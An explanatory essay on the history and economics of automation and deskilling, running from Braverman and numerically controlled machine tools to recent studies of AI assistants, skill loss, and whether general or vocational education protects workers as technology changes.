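Braverman's main example was numerical control, in which a coded tape guides a machine tool. He saw no technical reason why a machinist, who already knew how to cut metal, should not write the program and run the machine. Employers instead divided the work among three people. A parts programmer, increasingly a graduate of a two-year college, turned the drawing into a planning sheet. A typist, usually a woman paid hardly more than half a machinist's wage, punched the tape. An operator then tended the machine. In a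 University of Michigan survey, companies reported that training someone to make identical parts by conventional methods cost about twelve times as much as training someone to make them by numerical control. Braverman took this to mean that four months of training would be enough where a machinist had needed four years.

Charles Babbage had explained in 1832 why employers gain by dividing work like this. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which two need a machinist at $6 an hour and eight need only an operator at $3. An employer who gives the whole job to the machinist pays $60. Splitting it between the two workers reduces the wages to $12 + $24 = $36, even if the machine cuts no faster.

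Braverman also attacked the standard example of a job that automation had improved, that of the chemical plant operator. Sociologists admired the operator, who worked in clean surroundings and read instruments, but Braverman asked whether a dial was any harder to read than a clock. In June 1971 the best-paid class of chemical operators earned less on average than the worst-paid class of maintenance mechanics. This pay gap is fair evidence that employers did not regard the operator's job as highly skilled, although pay also depends on how well each group can bargain.

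### The machine that copied a machinist

In *Social choice in machine design*, David Noble (1979) asked why engineers had automated machine tools with numerical control when they already had record-playback, which General Electric and a smaller firm, Gisholt, developed in 1946 and 1947. With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded its own movements on magnetic tape, and playing back the tape produced identical parts. With numerical control, a programmer calculated the movements from a drawing, and nobody had to make the part first. Both methods could work to a thousandth of an inch, but only record-playback depended on the machinist's skill.

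Managers who saw record-playback demonstrated showed little interest. One asked for a machine that would "do what we say, not what we do". Wiener was warning in the same years about machines that do exactly what people tell them. A General Electric engineer who worked on both methods told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds, cuts and output, whereas numerical control gave that control to managers. Machinists had long used their control to limit how fast they worked, and in 1946 they had led the biggest strike in General Electric's history.

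Noble also asked two managers at a Connecticut plant why their operators did not write the simpler programs themselves. They said the operators would not understand the language. When he pointed out that operators read the punched tape to spot mistakes before they happened, one of the managers confided that they did not want operators to do the programming.

Noble conceded that there were also good technical reasons for the choice. The Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts that needed control along four or five axes, which record-playback could not manage. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and paid to put more than a hundred of the machines into factories. Numerical control was also expected to save more on the jigs and templates that hold and guide the work.

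Some of the pressure came from MIT's engineers rather than from managers or the Air Force. Noble recounts how John Parsons, the aircraft subcontractor who conceived the idea, hired MIT to do the research and then lost control of it. The engineers wanted a universal system and a long research programme, and the project grew far beyond Parsons's contract. They knew little about cutting metal, so they can hardly have been trying to settle a shop-floor dispute.

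The Air Force's needs are enough to explain why aircraft makers chose numerical control, but not why small workshops, which had simpler parts and no programmers, never got record-playback, the cheaper method. Managers' wish for control may be part of the reason. Business strategy is another part, since a leading maker of numerical controls bought Gisholt and shelved its system. In a 1968 British study, Erik Christiansen found that machinists kept both their pay and control of the whole job only where record-playback or a similar method was in use, which suggests that the choice mattered to workers. However, he found only six record-playback machines.

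### Counting everyone

Braverman's critics often accused him of nostalgia for the craftsman, a charge he had answered in his introduction, as Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out. A more serious objection is that he chose his examples selectively. Attewell's *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987) criticised the theory, evidence and methods behind the deskilling thesis, with particular attention to how computers had changed clerical work. Adler's *Automation and skill* (1987) reported that research in several countries was starting to favour the opposite view, that automation worked best where people took on broader responsibilities.

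Bright also had no way to calculate the overall change in skill when a machine reduced the dexterity a job needed but increased the responsibility. Adler and Borys (1994), in *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work*, did this by weighting each skill by what employers paid for it. They matched 20.3 million manufacturing employees in the 1980 census to official ratings of what each occupation demanded, then compared industries that had more machinery per worker with those that had less. Some skills were higher in the more mechanised industries and others lower, but the weighted total showed a slight upgrading. Because they compared different industries in a single year, they could not observe what happened to a machinist when a new machine arrived.

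Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Automation After the Assembly Line*, came closer to that by tracking Braverman's example, machine tools, over time. They studied seven American metalworking industries from 1968 to 2009, as computers took over control of the tools. Industries that relied more on the types of tool computerized early, such as aircraft manufacture, gained college graduates and lost less-educated workers. Among non-union workers, even those with some college education lost ground. Many people in the affected industries went back to college, and colleges added courses in the new technology.

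So Braverman was right that the machines replaced many skilled machinists, but the industries as a whole came to employ more educated people. The same division appears around the world. In *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers*, Kunst (2019) found that across 86 countries, craftsmen such as loom fixers earned about 37 per cent more than other production workers in the 1950s, but only about 9 per cent more in the 2000s. In a separate sample of 44 countries, the ratio of craftsmen to other production workers fell from 4.9 to 1.4 between the mid-1970s and about 2009. Kunst found no matching rise in the pay of the other production workers, so any demanding new tasks seem to have gone to office workers.

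### The race between education and technology

In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argued that new technology raised the demand for educated workers throughout the twentieth century, while the pace at which schools and colleges supplied them changed. Graduates' pay advantage over other workers grows when supply falls behind demand and stays the same when both grow at the same rate.

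In their formula, the annual growth in graduates' pay advantage equals the difference between the growth in relative demand for graduates and the growth in their relative supply, divided by a number that measures how easily employers can substitute other workers. Goldin and Katz estimated that number at about 1.64. From 1960 to 1980 demand and supply both grew by a little under 4 per cent a year, so the advantage barely changed. From 1980 to 2005 demand grew by about 3.5 per cent a year and supply by only 2 per cent, so the advantage grew by (3.5 − 2)/1.64, or about 0.9 per cent a year.

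Demand for educated workers grew hardly any faster after 1980, despite the computer, so Goldin and Katz attribute the wider pay gap mainly to the slowdown in schooling. But they measured skill mostly by years of education. Kunst's craftsmen had about as much schooling as the workers beside them and had learned their trade on the job, so the education statistics did not change when a machine made that trade worthless.

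### How a job splits into tasks

*Toward a Socioeconomic Company-Level Theory of Automation at Work* describes how economists then moved from the idea that technology favours skilled workers to the idea that it replaces routine work. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane led this change in 2003. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, which is nearly what Wiener had meant by routine judgment. Book-keeping and much assembly work are routine in this sense. The three economists classed medical diagnosis, legal writing and truck driving as non-routine because nobody could write down all the rules for them.

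Their model treats output as

*Q* = (*R* + *C*)^(1 − *β*) × *N*^*β*

where *R* is routine labour, *C* is computers, *N* is non-routine labour and *β* is a number between 0 and 1. Computers are added to routine labour because they can take its place, but they make non-routine labour more productive. Suppose *β* is one half and a firm has 100 units each of routine input and non-routine labour, so that it produces 100. If cheap computers raise the routine input to 400, output doubles to 200. One more unit of non-routine labour now adds twice as much as before, and one more unit of routine labour adds half as much. Routine workers' pay falls with the price of the computer, as Wiener expected, but other people's pay rises.

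Autor, Levy and Murnane estimated that such shifts could explain 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of this effect came from changes within occupations, which a count of job titles would have missed.

The job of computer support specialist shows how this can happen. *Impacts of machine learning on work* notes that the US Labor Department's database lists sixteen tasks for the job, including answering users' questions, overseeing the daily performance of systems and diagnosing problems. The hours and training times in this table are invented.

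| Task | Hours a week | Months to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Answering standard questions | 20 | 1 |
| Overseeing daily performance | 8 | 3 |
| Diagnosing unusual faults | 12 | 24 |

Weighted by hours, the tasks in this job take an average of 8.3 months to learn. If a chatbot answers the standard questions, the average for the remaining work rises to 15.6 months, and only people who can diagnose faults are worth hiring. If a program diagnoses the faults instead, it takes over fewer hours than the chatbot would, but the average falls to 1.6 months and almost anyone can do the job.

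In 2025 Autor and Neil Thompson found both patterns in American data. When computers took over the simpler work of accounting clerks, the clerks' pay rose and their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their work to computers, and their pay fell while their numbers rose. Bank tellers were more like the accounting clerks. As the IMF (2015) explains, cash machines took over much of the cash handling, and dealing with customers, especially small businesses whose needs no machine could meet, became the more valuable part of the job.

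The chatbot in the example also does damage that doesn't show up in the averages. Beginners used to answer standard questions while they learned to diagnose faults. If a machine does the easy work, the employer still needs experts but has less reason to train any.

The distinction between routine and non-routine work has become less useful since 2003, because language models now write legal documents and suggest diagnoses without explicit rules, and driverless vehicles carry passengers. It still matters whether a machine removes the easy or the expert part of a job, and researchers have begun to test this with AI.

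### Novices and experts

One of the largest studies supports the view that AI helps beginners most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. The least skilled improved by 30 per cent or more, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

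The assistant had learned from conversations in which the best agents did well, so it copied expert workers' skill and passed it to everyone else, rather like General Electric's record-playback machine. But the machinist had to be there to make each new kind of part, whereas the company could keep using what its best agents had said after they left. The study covers one company and an early language model, and the company did not choose at random who got the assistant first.

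Randomised trials with programmers had similar results. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined three trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with an AI assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent. Less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it.

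AI slowed experts down in a small trial in early 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. That result no longer describes current tools. When METR repeated the experiment with newer ones, programmers from the original group took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI. The estimate was uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect, but it probably understates the benefit, because some programmers left out tasks they did not want to do without AI.

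Beginners do not always gain the most, either. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either an AI adviser or a written guide. On average, the adviser made no difference, but owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15 per cent, while those already struggling did about 8 per cent worse. A support agent can send a suggested reply unchanged, but a shopkeeper has to judge whether advice suits the shop. AI seems to narrow the gap between novices and experts when its answers are ready to use, and to widen it when users have to judge the answers themselves.

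### Losing a skill and never learning it

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before the clinics adopted it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648. All 19 doctors were experienced, so if AI caused the fall, even people with years of practice lost skill quickly. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the clinics were doing more examinations in the later period, which may have tired the doctors or changed the mix of patients.

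For people still learning, the evidence is stronger because the experiments were randomised. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic reported an experiment in which 52 programmers had to use an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz straight after the task, the programmers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assistant saved only about two minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who asked it to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. The experiment did not test how much either group remembered later.

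Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found something similar among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than students without one, but scored 17 per cent lower in an exam where no one could use it. A version that gave hints instead of answers more than doubled practice scores and did not lower exam scores.

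The customer-support study is the main evidence on the other side. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for a while still worked faster than before they got it, so they had evidently learned from its suggestions. They had still talked to customers themselves and chosen what to send, whereas many of the programmers who did badly in the quiz had let the AI do the part they were supposed to be learning.

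### Narrow or broad skill

AI can supply some breadth. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop ideas for new products, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Without AI, researchers proposed technical ideas and marketing people proposed commercial ones. With it, both groups produced balanced proposals, and people working alone did about as well as pairs without it. However, the experiment lasted a day, and the judges rated proposals rather than products on the market.

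Another 2025 experiment suggests how far this breadth extends. Luca Vendraminelli and colleagues asked employees of a British trading company to plan and write articles, which was normally the job of its web analysts. With AI, marketing specialists wrote about as well as the analysts. Technology specialists could plan an article but not write one to the same standard, apparently because they knew too little about the work to use the AI's draft well. This finding resembles Arturo Rosenblueth's rule that each member of a scientific team should know a neighbouring field well enough to criticise work in it.

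A little knowledge of many subjects is therefore becoming easy to get, but the ability to judge an answer is still hard to acquire. People usually acquire it by doing one kind of work in depth, and the experiments on learning suggest that they should do some of that work without AI. Relying on a single speciality is still risky, as Kunst's craftsmen discovered. Kunst wants governments to share the risk through safety nets and subsidised retraining, and does not advise workers to avoid specialising.

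A second skill can also reduce the risk, but only if the same machine does not replace both. Suppose a specialist earns $40 an hour, and a worker who has divided her training between two skills earns $34 from either. Each skill has a 30 per cent chance of becoming worthless, and anyone left without one earns $15. The specialist earns $32.50 on average. If the two skills fail independently, the other worker averages almost as much, $32.29, and her chance of losing everything she trained for is only 9 per cent. If they fail together, that chance rises to 30 per cent and her average falls to $28.30. One language model can replace both skills of a bookkeeper who learns to write advertisements, but if she learns to repair boilers instead, replacing both would also require a very capable robot.

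## Whether general education protects workers when technology changes

Supporters of general education argue that broad study makes people better at learning whatever work comes next, whereas a bookkeeper who learns to repair boilers gains only one other trade. The Harvard Committee made this argument briefly in 1945, without figures. Later readers have associated it with Wiener, whose own reasons for breadth had little to do with jobs. Economists expressed the argument mathematically in the 1960s and have since tested it on records from more than a dozen countries. Simple comparisons mostly favour general education, but most studies that better account for how students end up in different schools do not, at least for workers under fifty.

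### A model of catching up

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, argued that schooling matters most in work that keeps changing. Economists at the time usually assumed that it made a person better at a fixed job. Nelson and Phelps ranked jobs by how much they require adapting to change. They put running a power saw and diagnosing a fault in a car near the bottom, because people in those jobs make much the same decisions year after year. Managers ranked higher because they have to decide which new methods to adopt and when.

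Nelson and Phelps took their evidence from American farms. Farmers with more schooling tended to adopt profitable innovations earlier, because they could follow the farm journals and the Department of Agriculture's advice well enough to tell good ideas from bad ones. A farmer who understood little of a technical article was wise to wait and see how his neighbours did. Nelson and Phelps admitted in a footnote that some farmers may have been both educated and enterprising because they came from prosperous families. Most later research on schooling has also had to separate the effects of education from those of family background.

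In their model, *T* is the best technology available, *A* is the technology in use, and *h* is the education of the people who choose the methods. Practice improves at the rate

growth of *A* = Φ(*h*) × (*T* − *A*)/*A*

where Φ is a number that rises with education. The further practice lags behind, the more there is to copy and the faster it improves. Suppose *T* grows steadily at a rate *g*. If practice grows faster than that, the gap narrows and growth slows. If practice grows more slowly, the gap widens and growth picks up. In the long run both grow at *g*, so the lasting gap is

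(*T* − *A*)/*A* = *g*/Φ(*h*)

The table works this out for two levels of education, one of which makes Φ twice as large as the other.

| Growth of best technology | Gap when Φ = 0.05 | Gap when Φ = 0.10 | Gain in technology used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% a year | 40% | 20% | 17% |
| 4% a year | 80% | 40% | 29% |

The technology in use is *T*/1.4 with a gap of 40 per cent and *T*/1.2 with a gap of 20 per cent, which is 17 per cent higher. When technology advances twice as fast, the same improvement in education raises the technology in use by 29 per cent. If technology stands still, everybody catches up eventually and education adds nothing.

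This is a good reason to expect higher returns to education when technology changes quickly, but it gives little reason to favour broad education over narrow. In the model, *h* is the amount of education, and a course in farm machinery could raise it as well as a course in history. The model also describes the people who adopt new methods, not the people those methods replace. An educated manager who buys a labour-saving machine early puts his machinist out of work sooner. In 2004 Dirk Krueger and Krishna Kumar extended the idea to different kinds of schooling, and argued that Europe's reliance on vocational training had slowed its adoption of new technology compared with the United States. But Europe and the United States differ in so many ways that comparing their growth rates cannot settle whether schooling was responsible.

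Language models may also weaken the link between schooling and adoption, since a farmer can now ask one to explain the technical article. Suppose this help adds 0.05 to both values of Φ. At 4 per cent growth, the gaps become 40 and 27 per cent, and the advantage of the better educated falls from 29 per cent to about 11 per cent. But language models may not help everyone equally. Among the Kenyan business owners given an AI adviser, those already doing well gained and those who were struggling lost.

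### Eleven countries over a working life

The main evidence that general education protects workers comes from Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues' *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (2017). They suspected that vocational schooling helps people get their first job but that the skills it teaches become outdated faster, so the advantage should shrink with age. They used the International Adult Literacy Survey, which ran from 1994 to 1998, recorded people's schooling and jobs, and tested their reading and numeracy. Their main sample was men aged 16 to 65 who had finished at least secondary school, in eleven countries with large vocational systems. They left out women because the share of women in work had changed so much between generations.

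At any age, men with the two kinds of schooling may differ in ability or family background. Hanushek and colleagues therefore concentrated on how the difference in employment changed with age. In their simplest estimate, men with a general education compared with the others as follows, in percentage points:

difference in employment = −6.9 + 0.21 × (age − 16)

They start 6.9 points behind, draw level at about age 49 and are roughly 2 points ahead by 60. Allowing for literacy scores moved the crossover to 54. The pattern was strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, where apprentices spend much of their training at work. It was absent in the United States, Italy, Chile and New Zealand. That may be because few people there have a clearly vocational education, and most Americans in the survey did not specify which kind they had.

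Hanushek and colleagues also tested whether vocational workers stop working earlier because their bodies wear out. They used a 2006 German survey of 118,604 men, which recorded the last occupation even of those without a job. The pattern remained when they compared men within the same 88 occupational groups, when they dropped the occupations in which most workers often carried heavy loads, and when they dropped those in which most workers often stood. With the standing occupations dropped, men with a general education were 13.6 percentage points less likely than vocationally educated men to have a job at 16, equally likely at 43 and 11.5 points more likely at 65.

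Researchers used Austrian records to study men who had lost their jobs because a plant closed, a cause unrelated to any wish to retire. They matched 3,417 such men with 21,504 similar men whose plants stayed open, and followed them for up to ten years. Blue-collar workers lost less employment than white-collar workers below the age of 50, but more above it. However, the records did not include education, so the researchers used blue-collar work as a substitute for vocational training. Only about 13 per cent of white-collar workers had a clearly general education, so the result may reflect the difference between manual and office work more than the difference in schooling.

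Later training may explain part of the pattern. In the literacy survey, 37 per cent of men with a general education had taken a work-related course in the past year, compared with 30 per cent of those with a vocational education. In the apprenticeship countries the difference grew with age. Hanushek and colleagues could not tell whether general education makes people adaptable or only makes further courses easier to take. If the courses keep people employed, a government could pay for older toolmakers to attend them without changing the schools.

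The late advantage of a general education also has to be large to make up for a slow start. The researchers added up expected earnings from age 16, discounting future earnings by 3 per cent a year. Men with a general education came out 24 per cent ahead in Germany and 6 per cent ahead in Denmark, but in Switzerland men with a vocational education came out 8 per cent ahead. The researchers point out that the Swiss economy had grown half as fast as those of other rich countries, which would fit the Nelson–Phelps model. But three countries are too few to establish a pattern, and Switzerland's apprenticeships may have been better.

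### How selection can mislead

The conclusion also assumes that today's older workers show what will happen to today's young ones. The survey covered each man only once, so it compared a 25-year-old with a different man of 55. If general schools had become less selective since the older men attended, the comparison could show a benefit from age that did not exist.

Suppose schooling has no effect on employment, and that at every age 90 per cent of able men and 70 per cent of other men have jobs. In the older generation, able men made up 80 per cent of general students and 40 per cent of vocational students, so 86 per cent of the general group and 78 per cent of the vocational group have jobs. The general schools then expanded, and only 60 per cent of their students in the younger generation are able, so 82 per cent have jobs. If the vocational group has not changed, the general group's advantage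 is 4 points among the young and 8 among the old. The advantage of general education therefore appears to double with age, even though schooling has no effect.

To address this problem, Hanushek and colleagues allowed for literacy, parents' education and changes in the size of each group. They found that better readers were no more likely to have chosen general education in one generation than in another. This is reassuring, but a man's reading score at 55 partly reflects the work he has done for thirty years. In the literacy survey, they also counted any university degree as general education, including one in engineering. The pattern does not depend on this choice, because it held among men who had gone no further than secondary school. But general education in this sense is very different from studying the Harvard Committee's great texts.

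### Romania, Sweden and Finland

Researchers can avoid selection bias when a government changes the rules for everyone born after a certain date, as Romania did in 1973. Until then, pupils could leave general classes after the eighth grade and spend about three years in a vocational school, mostly on practical training. The reform made them take two more years of general education first. It affected children born on or after 1 January 1959, so boys born a few days apart on either side of that date had very different schooling but spent about the same total number of years in school.

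Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2010), in *General Education versus Vocational Training*, followed these men through the collapse of communism, a severe test of adaptability. Industry's share of Romanian employment fell from almost 45 per cent in 1989 to about 30 per cent in 1995. In a simple comparison, general education seems valuable. Men who had trained for a trade earned about 7 per cent less in the late 1990s than men with a general education, and their unemployment rate in 2002 was 4.7 percentage points higher.

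The reform reduced the share of secondary-educated men with vocational training by about 13 percentage points, and in 1992 men born just after the cut-off were less likely to be in manual and craft jobs than those born just before it. But the two groups' unemployment and pay did not differ significantly. When Romania closed or cut back many state firms after 1997, vocational workers seemed to suffer more than generally educated workers in a simple comparison, but men born just before and just after the cut-off suffered similarly. Malamud and Pop-Eleches concluded that general education had seemed beneficial mostly because abler students had chosen it.

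The estimate for pay is imprecise enough that replacing a year of vocational training with a year of general schooling could have raised or lowered wages by roughly a tenth. The oldest men were only 46 in 2002, younger than the age at which general education became an advantage in the eleven countries.

From the late 1980s, some regions of Sweden tried out vocational programmes that lasted three years instead of two and had much more general content. Hall (2013), in *Does more general education reduce the risk of future unemployment?*, compared employment during the 2008–2010 recession among former students from regions that joined the trial at different times. The longer, broader programmes did not protect students from unemployment. Those with poor grades faced a higher risk of it, probably because more of them had dropped out of the longer programmes.

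Finland's admissions system allows a different comparison. Pupils rank the secondary programmes they apply to, and popular programmes admit those with the highest scores. If the cut-off is 7.5, an applicant with 7.51 gets in and one with 7.49 does not, although they are almost equally able. Applicants do not know their final grades when they apply, so they can hardly aim for one side of the cut-off. Silliman and Virtanen (2021), in *Labor market returns to vocational secondary education*, used such cut-offs to study people who left compulsory school between 1996 and 2000 and had applied to both general and vocational programmes.

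On average, Finns from the general track overtook those from the vocational track at 27 or 28, and at 33 they earned €4,000 a year more. Among applicants near the admission cut-offs, however, admission to the vocational track raised annual income by 6 per cent seventeen years later, and the advantage showed no sign of fading. Silliman and Virtanen calculated that it was unlikely to turn into a loss by retirement. The vocational applicants were also no more likely to work in occupations rated at risk of automation, though those ratings were made before language models could do office work.

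These results apply to applicants in the middle of the ability range. Silliman and Virtanen suggest that vocational education may be even more beneficial for weak students who apply only to it, and may harm strong students who apply only to the general track. Finnish vocational schooling is broader than a German apprenticeship. The schools also teach mathematics and languages, and their graduates can go on to higher education.

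The studies are easier to reconcile when one looks at how old the workers were.

| Place | What researchers compared | Oldest age observed | Result of more general education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven countries | Men with general and vocational schooling | 65 | Less employment when young, more after about 50 |
| Romania | Birthdays on either side of a reform | 46 | Fewer manual jobs at first; no clear effect on unemployment or pay |
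| Sweden | Regions with and without broader vocational courses | Late thirties | No protection in a recession |
| Finland | Applicants on either side of a cut-off | 33 | Lower income |

None of the three better-designed studies follows workers to the ages at which Hanushek and colleagues found the benefit, so general education may still protect people after 50. But Romania's upheaval and Sweden's recession were the kind of shock in which adaptability should have helped younger workers too, and no benefit appeared. Research on similar reforms in the Netherlands also found no benefit from extra general content. A Norwegian reform raised earnings, but Silliman and Virtanen attribute this to the students it attracted into the vocational track.

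Another Finnish study casts doubt on the idea that general schooling makes people adaptable by improving skills that are useful in many jobs. In *Effect of Secondary Education on Cognitive and Non-cognitive Skills*, Ollikainen, Pekkarinen and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of admission cut-offs, along with results from the tests that almost all Finnish men take when they begin military service. Men from the general track scored much higher on average, but the difference came from selection. For applicants near the cut-off, which track they entered made no detectable difference to their reasoning or to personality traits such as self-confidence.

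All of this research concerns the choice between tracks at secondary school. The American committees of the 1940s instead wanted college students to take some broad courses while also training in a speciality. Nobody has assigned students to such courses by lottery and followed them for forty years.

### How fast technical skills date

College students face a related choice between a technical subject, whose skills may soon be out of date, and one that changes slowly. In a 2020 study, David Deming and Kadeem Noray used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly employers' requirements changed, and found the fastest change in technical occupations. Graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering started with a large pay advantage that shrank rapidly over the following years. Many of them moved out of the fastest-changing jobs as they got older.

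Deming and Noray explained this as a race between learning and obsolescence. Suppose a graduate starts with 40 units of skill and learns 10 more each year. If 5 per cent of her skill goes out of date each year, she has about 104 units after ten years. If 20 per cent does, she has only about 49, little more than when she started. This would help explain why a software firm might prefer a new graduate to an experienced worker, and why a history teacher's experience keeps its value.

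*College Majors and Earnings Growth* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, contradicts Deming and Noray's finding about pay. In its long-term records of the same people's earnings, pay grew at least as fast for engineering and computer science graduates as for graduates in the humanities, education, psychology and similar fields. Deming and Noray had compared people who graduated in different years, which raises the same difficulty as comparing Germans aged 25 and 55.

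For example, suppose programmers aged 25 earn 40 per cent more than their humanities classmates, while programmers aged 45 earn 20 per cent more. If the older programmers started with an advantage of only 10 per cent, because fewer firms wanted programmers at the time, their advantage has doubled, even though comparing the two age groups makes it seem to halve. Distinguishing a growing advantage from a shrinking one requires records that follow the same people, so the Census result is the more convincing of the two.

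Skills can become outdated quickly even while pay keeps rising. In the example above, a graduate who each year loses 20 per cent of her skill but learns 20 units instead of 10 has about 94 units after ten years, nearly as many as the person in the slow-changing field. Technical graduates may learn quickly, or their employers may give them more chances to learn. In either case, continual learning on the job would protect them, and neither a broad nor a narrow degree guarantees that.

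### Graduates' jobs as AI spreads

Recent unemployment figures have damaged computing's reputation as a safe choice for students. Ngo (2026) reports in *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate* that anthropology, one of the broadest social sciences, had the highest unemployment rate of 73 American college subjects in 2024, at 7.9 per cent of graduates aged 22 to 27. Computer engineering, one of the most technical degrees, was next at 7.8 per cent, and computer science was fifth at 7 per cent.

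The New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* put unemployment among recent graduates at about 5.7 per cent in early 2026, but 41.5 per cent were underemployed, working in jobs that do not usually require a degree. In the figures for 2023, philosophy graduates had about half the unemployment rate of computer science graduates, a comparison that defenders of the humanities like to quote. But about 41 per cent of philosophy graduates were underemployed, compared with about 17 per cent of computer science graduates.

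Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, rated each college subject by how many of the tasks in its recent graduates' jobs AI could perform. They then linked graduation records to earnings records so that they could find graduates wherever they worked. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, reports that after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, graduates in the tenth of subjects most exposed to AI became less likely to find work in the first few months after graduating, and their earnings fell substantially. More of them went into shops, hotels and restaurants, and fewer into information and professional services.

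The losses shrank as graduates moved to better jobs, but those in the most exposed subjects had not fully recovered by the end of the study. AI may be only one cause, because earnings in the most exposed group had started to weaken before ChatGPT was released, when technology firms were already cutting back. LinkedIn profiles also show that graduates have entered exposed jobs less often since the class of 2021. Hill long thought it was too early to judge, but now thinks it increasingly likely that AI is adding to the damage.

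Other sources give AI a smaller role. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* blames low hiring in all industries, and notes that the information sector employs only 2.3 per cent of young graduates. That figure is limited evidence, because it leaves out programmers who work for banks, hospitals and shops. The Daily Upside reports that researchers at the New York Fed attribute 64 per cent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, which makes it harder for managers to train beginners.

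The more serious limitation is that exposure does not measure how broad a degree is. An English graduate who would have gone into copywriting can be as exposed as a programmer, while a nurse with a narrow professional degree is much less exposed. The jobs a degree leads to seem to matter more than its breadth. Knowing how to do something that AI can also do is not necessarily a handicap either. Judging by millions of university syllabuses, graduates whose courses had covered more of what language models can do found their first jobs faster, and at higher pay, after ChatGPT appeared.

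### What universities, employers and AI companies recommend

Several people who build AI nevertheless recommend broad study. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic billionaire cofounder Jack Clark studied literature, not code* that Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks liberal arts degrees will do well and advises students to avoid "rote programming". Clark knows better than most people what the models can do, and his advice about programming fits the recent fall in hiring. But this doesn't show that studying literature is good preparation for work. His company also sells a tool that writes programs, and very few literature graduates go on to found an AI company.

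Education experts also say in CBS News' *Why the liberal arts can help young Americans prepare for the era of AI* that critical thinking and communication are becoming more valuable. Employers often say they agree. In a survey for 2025 by the National Association of Colleges and Employers, nearly 90 per cent said they looked for evidence of problem-solving on a graduate's CV. But engineering students also practise solving problems, so this doesn't particularly support studying the humanities. Salaries are better evidence of what employers want, and employers still pay new engineers far more than new graduates in philosophy or history.

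Universities have responded partly by adding AI to every subject. Ohio State University announced in 2025 that all its students, beginning with the class of 2029, would learn to use AI in their own fields. Purdue University now requires new undergraduates to develop a basic competence in AI. Like older general education requirements, these apply to every student, but they teach a tool that may change completely before the students graduate. Meanwhile, some institutions that praise broad study are offering less of it. In 2025, Indiana's public universities agreed to end, suspend or merge more than 400 programmes, many of them in languages and the humanities, under a state law aimed at degrees with few students.

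Other people in the AI industry favour the trades. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2025 that the economy would need hundreds of thousands of electricians, plumbers and carpenters to build data centres. Nvidia sells chips for data centres, so it has a commercial interest in their construction. Geoffrey Hinton, who does not share that interest, has also suggested plumbing, because he expects machines to take longer to match people at physical work. The slow progress of robots outside factories supports his view for now.

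Payroll figures also give some support to the advice to take vocational training. Brynjolfsson (2026) reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the least exposed. Many jobs in the growing group require practical training but no degree. The group also includes jobs that require hardly any training, so its growth does not prove that vocational courses helped workers.

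The case for vocational schooling is stronger for students who were never likely to go to university. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Silliman argued that people most at risk of low pay or unemployment need a high school that gives them "the skills they need to enter the workforce". His Finnish results support this, as does the fact that some weaker Swedish students dropped out of the longer courses. Advice to study literature is of little use to these students. The Finnish results also suggest that a general school may well be the better choice for a strong student who enjoys academic work.

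Students who choose a subject for its current job prospects also face a delay. In February, the New York Fed (2026) released unemployment rates by subject for 2024. A student who used them to choose a degree that autumn will graduate in about 2030, and thousands of others will have read the same figures. According to a Goldman Sachs analysis described in Fortune (2026), students have usually taken a few years to respond to changes in jobs and pay, though they may be moving faster this time because AI is so much in the news. After the dot-com crash, students turned away from computer science, and the number of American bachelor's degrees in computing fell from about 59,000 in 2004 to 38,000 in 2009. By then smartphones were creating new demand for programmers, and employers soon complained that they could not find enough.
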